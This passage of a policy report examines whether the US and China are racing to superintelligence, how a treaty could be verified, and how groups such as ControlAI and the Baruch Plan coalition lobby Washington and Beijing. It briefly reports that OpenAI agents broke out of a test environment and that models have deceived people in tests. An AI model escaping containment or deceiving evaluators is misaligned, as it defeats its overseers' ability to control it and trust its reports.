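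The Cold War also offers an example of enemies cooperating on a shared danger. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It had good reason to, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted. But the devices did not reduce either country's arsenal or slow the arms race, so this cooperation is a better precedent for sharing AI safety research than for a moratorium. Rendall and colleagues themselves think joint research might succeed even if stricter agreements fail.

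Leonard Dung is an author of this paper, of *Against racing to AGI*, and of Roussel and colleagues' model, so the three are not independent opinions.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks American politicians are responding to a threat that American companies largely invented. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argues that the real race is among American companies, while China pursues long-term development.

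Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors, describes how technology companies have promoted the story through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against AI safety rules, calling Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that OpenAI has argued against copyright restrictions by saying they would hurt America's chances against China. Companies clearly benefit from this argument, but it could still be true.

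The two governments' actions are better evidence. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI development has been far less secretive than the nuclear arms race. The United States has loosened its export controls several times, allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race. Triolo wrote in 2025 that the companies building China's most advanced models were all civilian, with few or no links to the military.

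Cruz's own evidence also suggests that China has other priorities. In *Will AI's future be American?*, Cruz cites a government plan to embed AI in 90% of the economy as proof of China's ambition, but a country could carry out that plan with ordinary AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that the two countries' goals differ so much that it is hard to call their competition a race.

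But Chinese companies do compete at the frontier, and some have larger ambitions. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute used the announcement to argue against a ban. A year later Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, November 2026) reported that the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist had called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The writer's impression was that Chinese companies had begun to take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

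A government's silence is weak evidence of whether it has a secret programme, because a government that had one would have good reason to keep quiet. In 1946 Soviet diplomats proposed banning the atomic bomb while their government was building one.

Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that there is little public evidence of a Chinese state effort to dominate the world through superintelligence. His claim is weaker if he also means that Chinese companies have no interest in building superintelligence. But the objection to the United States stopping alone does not depend on China's motives. A Chinese company that only wanted to sell better software to factories would still overtake an American rival that had stopped, if the Chinese company kept improving its models.

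China's motives matter more to the prospects for a treaty. A government that mainly wants AI for its factories and hospitals would give up less by renouncing superintelligence than one that wants to use it to rule the world. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about those motives, Beijing should be easier to persuade than Vance and Cruz suppose.

That could change if Washington acts as though the race is already under way. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could push China into joining one, and Triolo calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that some analysts think earlier American restrictions on Chinese technology sped up China's progress by forcing it to rely on itself, though nobody can know how China would have developed without them.

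### What inspectors could check

A treaty can be worth joining without perfect verification. In the worked case with C = 5, a state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that its rival is pausing too. If governments are less afraid of losing control, with C = 2, the state needs to be about 79% sure, so inspectors have to be much more reliable.

The largest data centres are the easiest thing to find, because satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines.

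It is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing, because developers use the same hardware to train models and to run them for customers. Some training consists largely of a model producing answers that a program grades, which looks much like ordinary use from the outside. To rerun declared jobs, as MIRI's draft proposes, inspectors would need access to code and weights that companies and armies want to keep secret.

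A medium-sized secret project might escape notice. Ten thousand H100 chips running efficiently could perform 10²⁶ operations in just under four months, a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. They would use roughly 15 megawatts including cooling, about as much as a large factory, and the building could pass for an ordinary warehouse from above. A country with ten million such chips could equip the project by hiding one chip in a thousand. Inspectors would need help from spies or whistleblowers to find it.

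Model weights and training methods leave almost no trace. Anyone can copy a model's weights onto a few disks, so no inspector could prove that a government had deleted every copy. A better training method can fit in a short document or in one researcher's memory. Like MIRI's drafters, Rendall and colleagues expect better methods to make hardware controls less effective over time, and they question whether governments would accept the necessary monitoring even if it were technically possible.

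China has a particular reason to distrust controls on chips. Triolo traces American export restrictions to the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the hardware. Most plans for verifying a treaty rest on the same idea. Since October 2022 the United States has used these restrictions to hold back Chinese companies. Beijing might reasonably worry that a complete list of its chips and data centres would help Washington hold them back more effectively, or choose targets to bomb. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign governments will also find it harder to count them without Chinese help.

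Inspectors could probably detect an enormous crash programme today, but they would be much less likely to find a smaller, slower one. Being able to detect only enormous programmes might be enough if superintelligence requires the largest data centres, because a country that cheated would have to build something visible. But if a hidden cluster of ten thousand chips is enough to develop superintelligence, a treaty would depend on espionage and on each government's fear of what its own project might do.

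### Which assumptions decide the argument

Vance and Yudkowsky could agree on every fact about China and still disagree about a treaty, because their most important disagreement is over how likely loss of control is and how much worse it would be than defeat. If Vance came to think that a race would probably end with AI killing Americans and Chinese alike, he would have reason to want a joint halt even with a government he detested. If Yudkowsky thought the danger was tiny, he would have little reason to give up an American lead.

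People also have a strong reason to fear cheating on a treaty if they expect the first superintelligence to give its owner permanent power over everyone else. That fear is weaker among those who expect rivals to catch up within a year or two.

Verification matters most to governments that fear both defeat and catastrophe. Better inspections could give these governments enough confidence to stop, but would not persuade one that would rather run a 40% risk of catastrophe than lose to its rival.

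## How do advocacy groups lobby Washington?

To join a treaty with China, the United States would need the president to negotiate it and two-thirds of the senators voting to approve it. A president can make a looser executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it. Congress can also restrict AI at home by ordinary law, if the president signs it or two-thirds of each house override a veto. Campaigners differ in whom they try to persuade. ControlAI lobbies congressional offices one at a time, while a much smaller group is trying to reach about a dozen people whom Donald Trump might listen to.

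### One office at a time

ControlAI, which started in Britain, asks legislators and their aides for private meetings, where its staff tell them that superintelligence could cause human extinction and argue that governments should ban it worldwide. In Britain, they also ask each legislator to support the campaign publicly. Supporters there include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Public supporters like these make it easier for other legislators to agree, just as experts find it easier to sign a statement after their colleagues have.

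A volunteer has published materials for citizens who want to meet legislators themselves (Torres, 2026). The materials draw on resources from ControlAI and PauseAI and are designed for a 30-minute meeting. A briefing paper for the legislator includes the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, quotations from the heads of AI companies, polls, and documented cases of AI systems misbehaving. It also proposes rules based on the government's existing national security powers. The visitor keeps a one-page card with memorable phrases, answers to common objections, and the request to make.

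Advocates probably spend much of the half-hour on basic information. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said in December 2025 that most lawmakers had still not heard about superintelligence and its dangers. MIRI's staff also visit officials in Washington. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they write that they often meet policymakers who think the companies have their AI under control, and regularly hear people in the industry say that regulation will fix the problem. In June 2025 a policy adviser they knew said that Congress mostly did not believe the companies' claims to be working on superintelligence. Legislators who think the companies are just competing to build better chatbots have no reason to want a treaty.

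That disbelief may have faded since OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a bill ready. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow them or shut them down, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The incident probably did more for this bill than any briefing, although earlier briefings may have helped some members understand the news.

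ControlAI publishes figures on its work, but it does not always count the same thing. The table combines ControlAI's claims with one from Torres. The first row comes from California Insider and the next four from *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

| When | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | British lawmakers backing the campaign | Over 100 |
| January 2026 | British lawmakers backing the campaign | Over 110 |
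| January 2026 | Lawmakers briefed | Over 200 |
| March 2026 | Lawmakers briefed | 279 |
| March 2026 | US congressional offices briefed | Over 90 |
| April 2026 | Congressional briefings, according to Torres | Over 140 |
| Since mid-2025 | Members of Congress and staff briefed | Over 100 |
| Since mid-2025 | Messages from American citizens to elected officials | Over 195,000 |

ControlAI seems to have sped up in early 2026. It briefed its first 200 or so lawmakers in a little over a year, then as many as 79 more in about two months. But in those two months, the number it had briefed in Canada and Germany rose from about 50 to over 100, so most of the growth probably came from those two countries.

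The American figures are harder to compare, because one office can have several briefings and one briefing can include several people. If all 90 offices belonged to individual members, ControlAI had reached about one in six of the 535 voting members by March, though in some offices it may have briefed only a junior aide. If each person who took part wrote to one representative and two senators, the 195,000 messages came from about 65,000 people, or roughly one American adult in 4,000.

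ControlAI's American page lists briefings and messages but no public supporters in Congress. Legislators are easier to sign up in Britain, partly because members of the House of Lords never face an election, while members of the US House face one every two years and may have to answer millions of dollars of hostile advertising. The British supporters also agreed to a fairly modest position. They recognised superintelligence as a threat to national security and backed rules for advanced AI, far short of a worldwide ban. Even so, they were only about 6% of the members of the British Parliament and the three devolved legislatures.

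ControlAI also says that its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where Miotti and a colleague testified. Debates and hearings make politicians discuss a subject many had never heard of, although they don't change the law.

ControlAI rejects moratoriums on data centres because they do not address the risk of extinction. This may alienate potential allies, since about half of Americans oppose new data centres in their area. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. ControlAI could reply that companies would keep training models in existing data centres. However, Sanders was using the halt as leverage to get such laws passed, so it might have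 led to the kind of law that ControlAI wants.

### The people Trump listens to

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is named after a 1946 American proposal for international control of the atomic bomb. Its president, Rufo Guerreschi, believes no AI treaty can work without the United States and China. Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for global AI governance, so Guerreschi thinks the outcome depends on whether Trump can be persuaded to support a treaty. The coalition therefore concentrates on about a dozen people who might persuade him, including J.D. Vance, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Steve Bannon.

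The coalition analysed 517 articles and videos and wrote a memo of more than 370 pages, with a psychological and philosophical profile of each target. It looks for people who can introduce it to the targets or their inner circles. It made its first "persuasion tour" of the United States in October 2025 and planned to visit Washington in February 2026.

Guerreschi presents the treaty as "The Deal of the Century", which Trump would lead with Xi. The United States proposed the original plan on 14 June 1946, the day Trump was born, so Guerreschi can say that Trump would finish what Truman started. He promises a legacy "worth 100 Nobel Peace Prizes", continued American economic leadership, protection from Chinese dominance, and safety for Trump's family. He says much less in this pitch about the inspectors Trump would have to let in.

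This plan makes some sense, because a president can change American policy quickly and Trump likes deals that he can call his own. It is also cheap. The coalition had received $60,000 in total, all from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and spent about $7,500 a month, a rate at which the money would last eight months. Guerreschi was asking for another $150,000 to $400,000.

There is little evidence that the plan could work. Guerreschi concludes from articles and videos that most of the targets are privately uncomfortable with an unrestrained race, but such sources mainly record what people say in public. Thiel looks like an especially poor prospect, because he has said that people who want to stop AI are doing the Antichrist's work. One of the coalition's ten member organisations is a working group of the World Federalist Movement, which makes the plan easy to attack as a globalist scheme.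 Guerreschi reports pages written, advisers recruited and a tour completed, but no meeting with any of the people he names.

If the coalition won Trump over, he could sign an executive agreement with Xi. But the next president could drop it in 2029 as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order on AI safety, unless Congress had by then turned it into law or the Senate had approved a treaty.

Guerreschi thinks a treaty would be worth having only if it also reduced the concentration of power and wealth. He finds it understandable that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that leads to an authoritarian dystopia.

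### Two appeals before the September summit

Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist and former Tea Party organiser, runs the Alliance for Secure AI. On 2 September 2026, three weeks before Xi visited Washington, he appealed to conservative readers in a Washington Examiner article, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*. He reminded them of Trump's book about making deals and urged Trump to secure a strong, "enforceable" and "verifiable" agreement with Xi, arguing that reckless competition was making loss of control of AI more likely.

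A conservative can accept this argument without trusting China or the UN. The American president would negotiate directly with his rival, as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev, and each side would check that the other had kept its word. The argument also presents the agreement as a test of Trump's skill, whereas asking him to submit to global rules would invite a refusal.

Later that month, Steinhauser declined to endorse a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence. He said they "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but "a more measured approach is necessary" (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). In the statement he did not name the parts he thought went too far, and his caution could have been sincere, tactical, or both. The bill would create a new federal department, threaten people with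 prison and stop American companies before China had agreed to anything, and many Republicans would object to all of that. A lobbyist who backed Sanders, the best-known socialist in Congress, might also find Republican offices less welcoming.

Steinhauser will eventually have to address the question, because a treaty that ended the competition would have to restrict what American companies can do, and Congress would have to set the penalty for violations.

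The Center for American Progress, a think tank with close ties to the Democratic Party, asked for less in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 10 September, two weeks before the summit. The report, by Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz, proposed that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns, share AI research and look for other possible areas of agreement. Its title echoes the letter that AI company employees had published in July. With a Republican in the White House, the report has little chance of becoming an American negotiating position, but Democratic members of Congress and officials in a future administration can use it. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked that month for something more specific, an agreement with China on "basic inspections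 and safety standards".

### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The sponsors argued that AI companies had already promised to stop if their technology became too dangerous. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, quotes such promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and says none of the three has done anything meaningful to back them up.

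The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, but its definition of superintelligence changed during September. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with the announcement, included any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban might have covered a product already on sale.

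According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the text introduced on 23 September refers to a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. That is a higher standard, though a court would still have to decide which tasks to count. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. MIRI uses nearly the same definition in its draft treaty, but nobody can safely run the test that would prove a system meets it.

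The reports also differ on what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are warning signs such as a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify its own functions. Roll Call says the bill would ban systems with these abilities. Stan says the bill's official summary lists one of them, self-modification, as a sign to watch for. The difference matters because existing models have deceived people in tests, so a strict ban on deception might remove many of them from the market.

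The pause would affect companies first. It would begin at once and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, which is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft and, by Belfield's figure, about half of what GPT-4 took. A company could still train a model with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1 used. At the rate of progress that MIRI's drafters assume, a run just under the limit in about two years would match a run of 10²⁶ today. Sanders and Casar's summary does not mention a limit on research into more efficient training, which MIRI's draft includes.

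The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public. A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor the most advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway.

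Under this arrangement, a hostile president like Trump could prolong the pause, which he presumably would not want, by refusing to appoint anyone, or end it quickly by filling the department with friends of the industry who would write weak rules. The sponsors would be relying on a future administration to make the department work as they intend.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors say is similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves a company or takes away its right to do business.

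The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, which the new department and the State Department would work on together. Export controls and coordination with allies would support the effort. Congress can set this goal, but it cannot make a president negotiate sincerely, and the president alone chooses what to offer. Under Trump, this part of the bill would probably produce little more than reports to Congress.

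Several AI company employees endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence under their own names, which few would probably have done a year earlier. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thought the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

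Cappelletti reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Congress had not passed it by early December. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Should an American pause wait for China?

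Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The heads of two AI companies had expressed a version of this view earlier in the year. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would too. In February, Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on the same condition.

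The objection is reasonable. Even MIRI, which strongly favors a halt, thinks that stopping alone would gain the United States little time. Stopping first would also leave the United States with less to offer in a negotiation, since China could benefit from the American pause without promising anything in return.

The position is also convenient for an executive, because he can support a pause in principle while his company continues training. If every government waits for the others to stop, none will. Casar replied that other industries cannot rely on voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. He is right, but his reply does not address what to do if China continues.

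Sanders compared the problem to the Cold War. He said Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had been "smart enough to understand" that he had to sit down with a communist, and he thought Americans could do that again. The comparison supports negotiating much better than pausing first. The United States began putting new missiles in Europe in 1983, when talks had failed, and removed them only after a 1987 treaty required both it and the Soviet Union to destroy such missiles.

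Sanders has a better precedent in nuclear testing. In 1992 a Democratic Congress attached a nine-month halt on American nuclear tests to an energy spending bill. It also told the president to plan for a worldwide ban by 1996, after which the United States would stop testing for good unless another country carried out a test. George H.W. Bush disliked the halt but signed the bill. Russia and France had already suspended their tests, and in 1996 governments finished a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the United States did not resume testing.

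Congress can halt an activity at home and let it resume if other countries don't stop, as it did with nuclear testing in 1992. A similar clause in an AI law would answer much of the industry's objection, since American companies could resume if China refused to stop within a fixed time. But the United States had already carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, so it lost little by stopping, and earthquake sensors could detect most cheating. An AI company would be giving up progress it badly wants, and a medium-sized Chinese project would be much harder to detect than an underground explosion.

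Roll Call also reported that the bill would require the department to pursue agreements. The article did not mention any condition that would end the pause if talks failed. A senator who fears both AI and China might find it easier to vote for a bill with such a condition.

### The money against regulation

AI companies can lobby Congress directly. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI contacted several congressional offices and urged members to act. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had just announced that it would lobby for compulsory national safety rules and work towards global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

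Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has been one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most AI regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and his wife, and others. By the end of that year it said it had raised $125 million, around 2,000 times the total funding of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. It wants a single federal law to replace state AI rules. Meta set up its own committees for state elections, with plans to spend about $65 million.

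In November 2025, Leading the Future announced its first target, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written an AI safety law and was running for Congress. The committee's allies ran advertisements attacking him for having worked at Palantir, whose software helps the government deport immigrants. One of the donors was Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. The cryptocurrency industry had used a similar approach in 2024, when its super PAC spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and hardly mentioned cryptocurrency. Advertisements like these make election results a poor guide to what voters think of AI, but they may still make other politicians afraid to write AI laws.

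Supporters of regulation now have money too, though less of it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded Public First in late 2025 and hoped to raise $50 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's political arm. Some people accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that only it can easily follow, and to them the donation looks like part of that effort. Carson took it to mean that candidates who supported safety rules could expect some help against Leading the Future.

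Neither side is paying for a treaty. Public First supports safeguards and openness, but campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence cannot assume that the candidates it helps will vote for one. Carson also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI rules, and he has borrowed some of his opponents' language. In June 2026 he warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI if the government improvised case by case instead of setting clear standards, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That argument will probably get a hearing in Washington, but presenting regulation as a way for America to stay ahead may make it harder to persuade legislators later to give up the race.

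People, as well as money, move between government and the companies. Tech Policy Press reported that Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, was about to take a senior job at OpenAI. Someone who has written the government's policy knows which officials matter and what they worry about, and a small nonprofit can rarely afford to hire such a person.

### What the midterms changed

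On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence must be at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1" (Mark, 2026, *Democrats are pushing to put America's AI industry under federal control*; see also Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*).

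The result does not show a defeat for Leading the Future or a victory for Public First, because both back candidates from both parties. The committees' full accounts for the year are not due until the end of January 2027, and even those will show only what each side spent, not how many votes the spending won.

In an NBC News exit poll that Mark cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two subjects, so someone angry about an electricity bill could give the same answer as someone afraid of extinction. The poll also doesn't show which candidates these voters chose.

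The most immediate change will be in the committees, where Democrats will take over the power to call hearings and demand documents in January. Several of them have promised to summon technology executives. Senator Ted Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, which received Sanders's data centre bill in March. But the next chair may not be an ally of the campaigners. The committee's senior Democrat has been Maria Cantwell, who has also said she wants to win against China.

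Passing a ban would be much harder than holding a hearing on one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto the ban if it passed. Overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. A treaty would need about as many senators, plus a president willing to negotiate it. Campaigners will therefore need a good number of Republican votes for either a law or a treaty, which gives groups like Steinhauser's a reason to keep some distance from Sanders.

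Progressives are already looking beyond Trump to the 2028 presidential election. Sanders wants the candidates to talk about superintelligence now, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). Several possible candidates have started talking about AI more generally. In September Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate it, and Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, signed an order to speed up independent oversight of AI companies in California.

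### How anyone could tell whether lobbying works

Nearly every figure for the campaigners' work comes from the campaigners, who need to impress donors. ControlAI counts briefings and messages, and Guerreschi counts pages and advisers. These figures measure how hard a group has worked, but not whether a legislator changed their mind after a meeting or would have done so anyway by reading the newspapers.

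The events of summer 2026 make it especially difficult to tell how much advocacy groups influenced the Sanders-Casar bill. Between ControlAI's first American briefings and the bill, AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment, employees of the leading AI companies asked for ways to slow down, and their chief executives asked governments for safeguards. Sanders's office mentioned the escape when it announced the bill, but did not credit an advocacy group.

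The best recent evidence that opponents of the industry can win is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Large technology companies had wanted the ban. State governors and attorneys general from both parties had opposed it, as had children's safety groups, so advocates of an AI treaty can claim only a small part of the credit. Asking senators to preserve states' existing powers was also easier than asking 67 of them to approve a treaty.

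ControlAI could better measure the effect of its briefings by listing the offices it has not yet visited, briefing a randomly chosen half first, and comparing how many lawmakers in each half sponsor a bill or make a public statement over the next six months. This would take little extra work beyond the briefings. The comparison would still miss lawmakers who changed their minds in private and were waiting for a safer time to say so.

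## How can anyone lobby Beijing?

A treaty also needs China's consent, but advocates cannot go from office to office in Beijing asking legislators to support one. The leaders of the Communist Party settle important policies before China's parliament, the National People's Congress, votes on them. Voters do not choose its nearly 3,000 members in competitive elections, so members can ignore letters about superintelligence without losing their seats.

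ControlAI has briefed hundreds of politicians in other countries, but as of October 2025 its guide *How to Help* stated that the group was "not directly working on advocacy in China" and offered to introduce volunteers to organisations that focus on the country. This had apparently not changed by early 2026, when the group reported briefing politicians in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany.

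### Why Washington's methods don't transfer

In Washington, a campaigner can give a reporter a story that embarrasses an official, but Chinese newspapers and broadcasters answer to the Party, and people who write online learn to censor themselves. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, that spread widely in September 2026. Liu was explaining how AI might lead to communism and better lives for everyone when he broke off, saying he was worried about the censors. But he freely predicted that AI would soon match his work, and admitted that he kept building it because rival companies would continue if he stopped.

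Western warnings about advanced AI do reach readers in China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines more than 60 mainland media sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. Many summarised the warnings accurately and with some urgency, but they often avoided the topics of Party control and rivalry with the United States. One widely reprinted commentary included Bernie Sanders's idea of a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. So an advocate can reach some Chinese readers by publishing a good essay in English, though Chinese editors will decide which parts those readers see.

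The law is a bigger obstacle than the censors. Since 2017, to operate in China, a foreign non-governmental organisation has needed either an office registered with the police and sponsored by an approved Chinese body, or a Chinese partner that files papers for each temporary activity. It may not carry out or fund political activities, and it may not avoid these rules by paying a Chinese person to act for it. A campaign in China like ControlAI's British one would almost certainly be illegal. Other regulations cover exchanges between universities and scientific institutes, which helps explain why so many existing channels run through universities.

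Breaking these rules is riskier for a Chinese partner than for a foreign campaigner, who can usually go home. In 2023 China widened its definition of espionage to cover documents and data relating to national security, so a scholar who told an American group about a state laboratory's chips could face prosecution. Even repeating an American demand can be unwise for a Chinese scientist if Beijing has just rejected it. After Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026).

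### Whom officials listen to

Chinese officials take advice from scientists and policy scholars, so a foreigner can try to reach them through someone they already trust, such as Xue Lan, Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi. Xue, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has advised the State Council, China's cabinet. In July 2026 the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, published a long interview with him about the risks of AI, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated. Yao, also at Tsinghua, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has briefed the UN Security Council.

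All three help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Unlike Britain's institute, which is part of the government, it is a network of existing institutions. Foreign researchers can talk to it, but it cannot commit the Chinese government to anything.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, is closer to an advocacy group. It publishes Chinese experts' views on AI safety in English and advises Chinese developers. In 2025 it helped the Shanghai AI Laboratory write a framework for managing severe risks, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for dangers that developers should never accept. Because its staff are based in China, they can have conversations that ControlAI can't. But they also depend on officials' goodwill, so they are unlikely to organise a public campaign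 against government policy.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from both countries. Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua founded them in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both of whom later signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help. The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that participants at the London meeting signed a warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They thought that within a year, terrorists or criminals with little technical skill might be able to carry out some of the cyberattacks that only states can manage now.

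Policy experts meet separately. Diplomats use "Track 1" for talks between officials, "Track 2" for talks between people outside government, and "Track 1.5" for talks that include both. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held Track 2 talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. The two had held 14 rounds by August 2026, about two a year, according to Tsinghua CISS (2026). Participants can try out an idea without committing their governments and then brief officials at home.

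One contributor to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* writes that experts in such talks discuss topics from loss of control to the meaning of technical terms, and that many have similar fears whatever their politics. People who think the talks are pointless probably don't attend, so this agreement may not extend far beyond the participants.

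Participants in recent meetings have paid a lot of attention to the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Chinese essays on the subject, grew partly out of talks in Munich that February with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. Both governments can oppose terrorists without slowing their own companies, which makes misuse a good subject for building trust. But agreement on it is weak evidence that either country would accept a moratorium.

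Volunteers have also started translating AI safety writing into Chinese. In *On Social Reality in China*, alkjash (2026) welcomes these projects but warns that readers may be deeply cynical about other people's motives and remember China's humiliation by foreign powers. alkjash left China at age four and describes the essay as intuitions and anecdotes. If the warning is right, even an accurate translation may fail because readers question the foreigners' motives.

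### Six days in April

In April 2026, shortly before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, three Americans went to China to talk about the risk of losing control of AI. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff, works at the Institute for Security and Technology. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who told Congress that nobody could win a race to superintelligence, runs the AI Policy Network. Karson Elmgren, who once worked at OpenAI, is a China specialist at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), published on 13 May, describes their trip.

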